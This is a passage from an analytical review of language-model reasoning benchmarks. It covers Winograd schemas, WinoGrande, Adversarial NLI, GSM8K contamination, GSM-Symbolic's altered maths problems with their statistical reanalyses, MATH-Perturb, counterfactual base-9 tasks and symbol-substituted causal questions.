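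Those associations can't account for scores near 90%. A model that got all 37 sentences right and guessed at the other 236 would average only 57%.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in 131 sentences where this reversed the answer, for example by exchanging the names Emma and Janie. The same GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and it changed its answer after only 63% of the swaps. A combination of 14 smaller models changed its answer after only 44%, so part of its success had depended on the particular names. The experiments stopped at GPT-2 and did not cover the much later models that came close to human accuracy.

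In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar and colleagues attributed models' high scores on Winograd schemas to lax scoring, leftover artifacts and knowledge leaked from large training sets. The usual scoring method counts each twin sentence separately, whereas a consistency score would require both answers to be right. When they corrected for these problems, existing models performed significantly worse. Kocijan and colleagues note that this analysis covered models fine-tuned for the task and doesn't show whether the same is true of models such as GPT-3.

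Later models may also have seen the test itself, because they trained on huge amounts of web text. The paper by Levesque and colleagues prints more than 30 schemas with answers, and it links to over 100 more online. They had called the schemas Google-proof on the assumption that nobody had posted the answers on the web.

Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The GLUE benchmark collection included a version of the task whose test items came from previously unreleased schemas. RoBERTa scored 89.0% on it in 2019, compared with about 65% for always giving the more common answer. Not all of these items had twins, so the result is weaker evidence against other shortcuts.

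### The verdict of its creators

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concludes that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but wasn't an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Two of the paper's co-authors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, were among the challenge's original proposers.

They think the original argument wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine must too. The schemas also covered only part of common sense. Only one, for instance, dealt with reasoning about what other people know or believe, so even a perfect score would have left much of it untested. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever techniques for one narrow problem without solving language understanding.

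Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can adequately test commonsense reasoning. They suggest asking for free-form answers about long documents, or having a system carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions, although free-form answers are harder to mark.

Their argument shows that scoring 90% on the schemas doesn't establish general common sense. It doesn't explain how the models reached that score, and nobody had identified a shortcut that would produce it. They also cite nonsensical answers from language models and mistakes by other AI systems as evidence, but those examples date from 2022 or earlier and can't be assumed to hold for current models.

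### Filtering out the easy questions

WinoGrande was meant to fix the Winograd Schema Challenge by making it larger and automatically removing its artifacts. An earlier commonsense benchmark, SWAG, had used a filter to select machine-written wrong endings for short descriptions, but the filter left many clues in the endings. Trichelair and colleagues found that BERT chose the right ending out of four 70.0% of the time without seeing the description, compared with 80.9% with the description.

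Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had people write all the text and used a filter only to discard questions. Paid workers wrote twin sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. To vary the topics, each pair had to contain a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Other workers checked the 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 survived. The researchers then applied an algorithm called AfLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering:

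1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on about 5,000 of the questions, then use it to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers. Discard the questions used for fine-tuning.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, and have it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
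3. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were right. A question that was left out of training 50 times and predicted correctly 40 times scores 0.8.
4. Remove the 500 highest-scoring questions, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions, or fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

This left 12,282 questions. In one of the removed pairs, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was weak in one version and strong in the other. The negative word, "weak", refers to the climber described negatively, and the positive word, "strong", refers to the other. Counting single words wouldn't reveal this pattern, because it depends on how two parts of the sentence match.

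It is less clear whether this is a shortcut, because knowing that weak climbers stick to beginner walls is also common sense. AfLite removes questions whose answers are easy to predict from the embeddings of a network already trained on the task, and it cannot distinguish artifacts from questions that the network can answer for good reasons.

### Before and after AfLite

To measure the effect of filtering, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those of questions whose answer was the second. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Along the main direction of variation, filtering reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12, while removing questions at random reduced it only to 2.51.

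They didn't report a model's accuracy on the unfiltered questions, but *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that filtering SNLI lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by about 30 points, to 62.6%.

On the filtered WinoGrande test, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, BERT 64.9% and people 94.0%. Both models scored near 50% when given only the blank and the words close to it or after it, so local word associations weren't enough to solve the task.

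RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 40,938 questions, most of which AfLite had rejected. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than guessing, but training on 10,234 questions drawn from the larger set brought it to 74.7%. RoBERTa therefore learned something from the rejected questions that worked on the questions AfLite had kept. It may have gained genuine knowledge, or it may have learned patterns that the kept questions still contain in weaker forms, and the experiment doesn't show which.

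Filtering also damaged the original design, because AfLite often removed one twin and kept the other. A rule that ignores the changed word was then no longer guaranteed to be right only half the time. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. They also found questions that word association could solve, such as one that asks whether a man with bipolar disorder or a man with anxiety had terrible nerves. Another mentions "square tablecloths" and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

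By 2021 a fine-tuned system called UNICORN had reached about 91% on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists later scores, including 87.5% for GPT-4, 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 80.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. GPT-4's lower score doesn't mean that models got worse, because UNICORN had trained on WinoGrande, whereas GPT-4 saw only a few examples in its prompt. The test answers aren't public, so many researchers report scores on the validation questions. The answers to those are public, which makes contamination harder to rule out.

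### Adversarial NLI

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people search for a model's mistakes. Each worker received a short passage and a label, then tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's prediction immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the label. The test sets contain only checked examples that had fooled the model, while the training set also includes examples that it got right.

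In one example, the passage contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged ones. The worker's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The correct label is "contradiction", but the model answered "entailment".

In the first round, the workers wrote against a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the second, the researchers switched to a group of RoBERTa models also trained on the first round's data and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For the third, they added the second round's data to the training set and drew passages from news, fiction, speech and other sources as well as Wikipedia. The models were harder to fool after the first round. Workers fooled them with an example that passed checking in 18.3% of attempts in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third.

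The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each round's test set. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the training data from all three rounds. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
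| XLNet, all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa, all data, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

BERT scored zero in the first round because the test contains only examples that this BERT model had got wrong, so the score doesn't measure how hard the round is. In the last two rows, which cover the second and third rounds, RoBERTa did barely better with the passage than without it. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests are difficult, since a RoBERTa trained only on the new data still scored about 86% on MultiNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores are also well above 33%, so the workers had left artifacts again, and these could account for most of the full model's correct answers in those rounds.

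### Tests selected against a model

Bowman and Dahl object in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that difficulty obtained in this way reflects the quirks of the model used for selection, and that the resulting test may not cover the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, if the model is good with numbers but bad with idioms, the workers will write mostly about idioms. A later model with the opposite strengths would look better than it is.

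The Adversarial NLI scores give this objection some support. With ordinary training, RoBERTa beat BERT by four points on MultiNLI and by almost 48 on the round whose examples were selected for fooling BERT, but it scored lower than BERT on both rounds selected for fooling RoBERTa. When trained on all the data, RoBERTa led XLNet by six points in the first round and trailed it in the other two. The models' ranking depended partly on which model the workers had been trying to fool.

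Nie and colleagues labelled 500 examples from each round and found that the share involving numbers or quantities fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third. The change in passages may explain some of this drop.

Nie and colleagues defend the method by arguing that the workers found weaknesses common to this class of model. Consistent with this, BERT scored about 29%, which is below chance, on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa, even though nobody had selected those examples against BERT. Nie and colleagues also used several RoBERTa models in the later rounds so that workers couldn't exploit the oddities of just one, and they suggest mixing different types of model in future. Adding the new data to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on Naik and colleagues' numerical stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%, although simple rules about the position of a phrase do as well on that test.

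Supporters of dynamic benchmarks also reply that no single round has to be final. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website where people write examples against current models, over as many rounds as researchers want. It hypothesizes that this will bring faster progress than fixed datasets by exposing weaknesses and supplying data to train better models. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that researchers had by then used the site for question answering and sentiment analysis as well as NLI.

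This is a good defence of using adversarial examples to find and repair failures, but it gives less support to treating the scores as measurements, because a new round targets a different model's weaknesses and may still miss large parts of the ability. To check how much of the ability the examples cover, researchers need a separate description of what they test. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) provides one by labelling every example in the three development sets with the kinds of inference it requires, so that researchers can compare models on each kind.

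## GSM-Symbolic: school mathematics problems with the details changed

The workers who wrote the Adversarial NLI questions looked for ones that a model would get wrong. Researchers can also start from questions that models usually get right and change the details. School mathematics suits this approach because a program can replace the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. A model that can solve the original problem should do about as well on the new version, while one that has only memorised the answer should fail.

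### GSM8K and its look-alikes

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 word problems, including a test set of 1,319. People wrote the problems, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each gets six. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, and estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors.

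The language models of 2021 did badly. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the scores of fine-tuned GPT-3 models and estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with a second model choosing among its answers. Much of the improvement came from training on problems that GPT-3.5 had written in the style of GSM8K. This training alone raised the small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%.

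By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K. They might have learned to solve such problems in general, or been trained on close imitations, as the *TinyGSM* model had. Their training data might also have contained test items or near copies of them, a problem known as contamination, because GSM8K had been on the web for years.

### GSM1k, a freshly written equivalent

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to find out how much the scores depended on GSM8K itself. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a different one with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Someone else then solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers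 were about as large as those in GSM8K.

Lower scores on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder than GSM8K's. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new set is probably no harder. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also scored about the same on both sets.

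Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The Gemma, Yi, Xwin and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to solve elementary problems, whether or not they had seen GSM8K, than that the companies behind them had been more careful to remove test items from the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

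Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation. For each model, they calculated how probable it found the text of the GSM8K test items:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives each piece of text given the text before it, and *c* is the number of characters. A model usually gives a higher value to an item it saw in training. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

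The exceptions suggest that contamination is not the only cause. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which had one of the largest drops, assigned fairly low probability to the test items. It was trained on synthetic examples of step-by-step solutions, which may have taught it the kinds of reasoning GSM8K requires. The Llemma models assigned high probability to the items, and their training data contained a few of them, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers may also have chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, which would inflate its score even if the model was never trained on a test item.

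Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems. Memorised answers can therefore explain only a small part of these scores.

### New names and numbers

GSM1k's problems are entirely new, whereas *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original problems and changes their details. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates with variables for the names and numbers. One problem gives a child's total number of toys and the numbers of building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, then asks how many are bouncy balls. In the template, all these quantities can vary as long as they add up correctly.

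The researchers filled each template 50 times, which produced 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt and an instruction to reason step by step. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher. Scores varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed.

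Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer. One original problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. One added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. A second adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which changes it to $18.

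Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not change the answer. The table gives scores for some of the models. All scores are averages over the 50 sets, except those in the first column.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
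| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Changing names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models' scores. GPT-4o's score was almost the same, and o1-mini's rose slightly. Scores varied much more between models when the problems had extra clauses, but those problems take more steps, so lower scores on them are to be expected.

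### The kiwi problem

In the best-known GSM-NoOp item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190$$

Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

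In another item, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 in total, and the task is to work out how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The prices given were already the current ones, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause. This hardly raised the scores of several models, though it helped some weaker ones considerably. The researchers concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They hypothesised that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate the steps of solutions in their training data. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) similarly cites many studies as having shown that models solve mathematical problems only by complex pattern matching.

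### How large a drop must be

Much of the variation between the 50 sets is what chance would produce, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving each problem. Its number of correct answers on *N* problems then has a variance of

$$N p (1 - p)$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4. About 95% of its scores should fall between 72 and 88, even if its ability never changes. The standard deviation is largest at 50% accuracy, so scores should also spread out as problems get harder and accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had interpreted this wider spread as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult.

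The same reasoning gives the smallest drop that chance is unlikely to explain. The standard error of the difference between two scores on $n_1$ and $n_2$ problems is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

With *p* = 0.8, 100 original problems and 5,000 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 0.040. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 7.9 points. The table gives the required drop in points for three levels of accuracy.

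| Accuracy | Against one new set of 100 | Against all 5,000 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| 80% | 11.1 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 6.0 | 4.3 |

Once there are thousands of new problems, adding more barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from using only 100 original problems. Phi-2's drop of 11.6 points is large enough to distinguish from this uncertainty, but Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points and GPT-4o-mini's drop of 3.3 points are too small.

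Using a similar test, Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, while one did significantly better. But most of the models' scores changed in the same direction. When they analyzed seven largely unrelated models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general drop.

Two of the four significant results are doubtful because the results table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists identical scores on the new problems for several pairs of related models. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version are both listed at 25.6, although they scored 50 and 33 on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version are both listed at 74.6, although they scored 61 and 74 on the originals. Gemma-7b's apparent 24-point drop and Llama3-8b's apparent 14-point gain may therefore come from copying errors.

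The simple calculation is also too strict in one respect, because it treats every problem as an independent draw even though each original shares a template with 50 of the new problems. If the originals were no different from the new versions, a model's score on them would usually fall within about two standard deviations of its average for the 50 sets. That range is about 73 to 85 for Gemma2-9b, which scored just outside it on the originals, at 87. For Phi-3.5-mini, the range is about 75 to 89, which includes its score of 88 on the originals.

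Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that nearly all the drops they tested were statistically significant. Their test treats the score on the originals as exact, although it comes from only 100 problems. In a later version of the paper, they accept that the drops are not significant on Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so each answer shouldn't be treated as a chance event with a fixed probability of success. Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a problem but failed a version with different names.

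This variation is a fair objection to calling the model a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't establish that the model matches patterns. A student who understands the method and is sometimes careless would show the same variation. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would make very few such mistakes on problems this simple, but they report no human scores on the new problems to support this.

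### Larger numbers

Some of the new problems also have harder arithmetic. In the original toy problem, the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template allows only totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it can't produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, then estimated the effect of the larger numbers. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all the toy problem's arithmetic right fell from 86.6% with smaller numbers to 82.1% with the template's. Llama3-8b-instruct's fell only from 99.0% to 98.2%.

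This estimate is for a single template. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's actual answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution has four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic might then account for about two of the eight percentage points the model lost.

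Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models to separate these effects. Their analysis allows each template to have its own difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = a + b\,v + u_t$$

Here *v* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, $u_t$ is the difficulty of template *t*, and *b* shows whether the new versions are harder for the model than the originals. By this measure, eight of the 20 models performed significantly differently on the new versions. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so the effect is probably real for some models. The other 12 may also have performed differently, but by amounts too small to detect with 100 originals.

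They also found that the numbers in the new problems were larger overall. Once they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for half of the eight models.

In another experiment, the models wrote a short Python program for each problem, and a computer ran it. Larger numbers then no longer significantly lowered accuracy for any of the eight models. For Phi-2, the gap between old and new problems remained when the researchers reworded the worked examples, but disappeared when the computer did the arithmetic. This is good evidence that Phi-2's main difficulty was calculation. For five of the other models, rewording the examples alone made the gap insignificant, so the wording of the original prompt may also have mattered.

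### When a clause sounds relevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, and the drops in the table range from 19 to 66 points. Neither chance nor arithmetic explains these results. The main objection is that the added clause may be misleading. People seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a reader could think the small kiwis should not be counted.

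*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 clauses for the replication. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117, including a remark that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. It rejected one in which three of a player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change the score.

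The drops were close to those of 2024 with all 945 clauses, but they shrank to between 0 and 2 points with the 117 accepted clauses, and none of these smaller drops was distinguishable from zero. The version of GPT-4o tested was already available to Apple's researchers in 2024, so later progress can't explain why its drop disappeared. Ambiguous clauses probably caused much of the original effect too, although nobody can check this without the original data.

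The filter may also have removed clauses that weren't ambiguous. GSM-NoOp is supposed to contain clauses that seem relevant but aren't, and a model asked to judge relevance may reject exactly those. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted about 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, so the two often disagreed about which were ambiguous. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

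A comparison with people, like the one Jia and Liang made for their added sentences, would better settle the matter. Neither *GSM-Symbolic* nor the replication reports one, so it is unclear how many people would answer 185 to the kiwi problem. Wrong answers to the inflation problem are harder to excuse, because it asks what Liam should pay "now".

### Small changes to competition problems

The strongest models of 2024 had little room left to improve on GSM8K, so researchers applied similar changes to harder problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of its hardest problems, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved by the same method, while the hard version requires a different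 method.

For example, in one problem, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 meet this condition, because the second presenter can be any of the ten people and the two neighbours can present in either order. The answer is therefore 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes by reducing it to the original problem and answering 1/12.

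| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple changes made almost no difference to the three reasoning models at the top of the table, which write out long solutions before answering. The drops for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are small enough that they could be due to chance with 279 problems. MetaMath-13B had clearly memorised training problems. It solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training set, but only 5.2% of those from the test set and 7.3% of the training problems after a simple change.

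All 18 models did much worse after the hard changes, but the students had deliberately made those problems more difficult. Huang and colleagues give no human scores for the two versions, so the drop alone doesn't show that models were repeating old solutions. They therefore read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers to hard versions of problems it could otherwise solve. They attributed about 40% to memorisation, meaning that the model applied the old method or answered as if the old conditions still held. If that share were typical, memorisation would explain roughly half of o1-mini's 16-point drop, but 20 answers are too few for a precise estimate. The share attributed to memorisation was 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

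These models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The models tested struggled mainly with changes that make a familiar method wrong, rather than with changed numbers as earlier models had. Showing a model the original problem with its solution could make it more likely to use the old method on the hard version.

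## Familiar tasks with unfamiliar wording, rules or answer options

Changing the numbers in school mathematics problems had little effect on the strongest models. Other researchers have changed the rules of a familiar task, replaced its nouns or altered the answer options. They try to keep the reasoning the same while removing anything a model could have memorized in training. If the score falls, they often conclude that the model relied on memory, but the score can also fall because the altered questions are harder or less natural, in which case people should do worse on them too.

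### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that language models could already do to some extent. They call the new versions counterfactual tasks because the conditions differ from those people normally assume.

One of the tasks is adding two-digit numbers in base 9. Everyday numbers are in base 10, where the left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and there is no digit 9. To add 38 and 45 in base 9, start with 8 + 5, which is thirteen. That makes one nine with four left over, so write 4 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is eight, so the answer is 84. Converting to everyday numbers confirms it:

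$$38_9 + 45_9 = (3 \times 9 + 8) + (4 \times 9 + 5) = 35 + 41 = 76 = 8 \times 9 + 4 = 84_9$$

Someone who forgot to work in base 9 would answer 83. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose base-9 and base-10 answers differ, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero.

A model might fail because it misunderstood the new rule, even if it could have applied the rule correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simpler question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, the model had to give the number that comes after a given number. For example, 20 comes after 18, because base 9 has no digit 9. Half of the 200 numbers in the check ended in 8 and half in 0. The number after 20 is 21 in either base, so a model that always used base 10 would score 50%.

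The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked the models to think step by step. The last column is the check for base 9.

| Model | Base 10 | Base 9 | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 77.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 98.7 | 0.9 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 53.5 |

All four models date from early 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do in 2026. Claude and PaLM-2 scored almost zero on the sums and about 50% on the check, which is what they would have scored if they had ignored the base. Their results therefore don't show whether they could add in base 9. GPT-4 mostly passed the check, so its low score is better evidence of how well it could add in base 9.

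GPT-4 also did worse on other tasks with changed rules, although it nearly always passed the check.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a program's output | Positions in a list count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
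| Completing a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must share a number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

In the chess task, GPT-4 always gave the correct new starting squares, but it did little better than chance (50%) when judging whether openings were legal.

### Harder or just less familiar

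Wu and colleagues tried to make the two versions of each task equally difficult, but they accept that this isn't always possible and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. In one task, the model has to give a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the tune in its usual key and then convert the note, so the changed task takes an extra step even for experts.

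The base-9 sums were also slightly harder than the ordinary ones because they included only sums whose answer changes with the base. All of these require carrying, whereas about a quarter of ordinary two-digit sums don't. But GPT-4 got 98.2% of the ordinary sums right, so carrying alone can't explain why it got only 38.6% of the base-9 sums right.

The differences between bases are better evidence that familiarity mattered. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Base 8 isn't obviously much easier than base 9, and base 16 needs six digits beyond 0–9. But programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so a model will have seen more examples of them.

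Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score to 88.4%. Since it could do most of these sums after seeing the method, the original score shows only that it didn't reliably use that method without help. The examples raised its score to 99.9% in base 8 but only 88.7% in base 16, so these more familiar bases no longer had a consistent advantage over base 9. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap between base 9 and base 10 remained.

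They report no human scores. They suggest that people might also do worse under time pressure but could adapt with enough time to think. This is plausible for base 9, but only testing people would show how large the human drop is.

Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model. Most scores on the changed tasks were above chance, and models that did better on the usual version generally did better on the changed one too.

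### Nouns replaced with symbols

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, kept the rules but removed familiar words. Their main test uses CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A program generates the questions from a diagram of what affects what and from probabilities. In one question, an alarm rings 66% of the time for people who drink coffee and 42% for those who don't, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The correct answer is "yes".

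A model is supposed to work out the answer from the numbers in the question. But if the question asks whether smoking increases the chance of cancer, a model could ignore the numbers and answer "yes" based on its training data. Caliper replaces the names of the causes and effects with symbols such as X1 and X2 and leaves the numbers unchanged.

Yu and Zhou also used two benchmarks without such numbers. CRASS has 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE has questions about which cause or effect of an event is more plausible. In both benchmarks, the program replaces every noun with a symbol.

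The table shows how many percentage points nine large models lost. The CLadder column covers questions about what would happen if someone changed one of the causes (interventions).

| Model | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.8 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.8 | 22.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.0 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
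| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.2 | 32.1 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.4 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.8 | 37.6 | 20.5 |
| Hermes 3 405B | −0.8 | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| Mean | 6.7 | 29.6 | 18.0 |

Yu and Zhou argue that the drops must come from the lost wording, because the causal structure stays the same. They conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning without familiar words.

### What the symbols remove

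That argument doesn't work for CRASS and e-CARE, because the nouns contain information that people would need too. Suppose the question is whether a glass broke or bounced after a boy dropped it on the pavement. With the nouns replaced, the question is whether X2 broke or bounced after X1 dropped it on X3. Nobody can answer that without knowing whether X2 is a glass or a ball.

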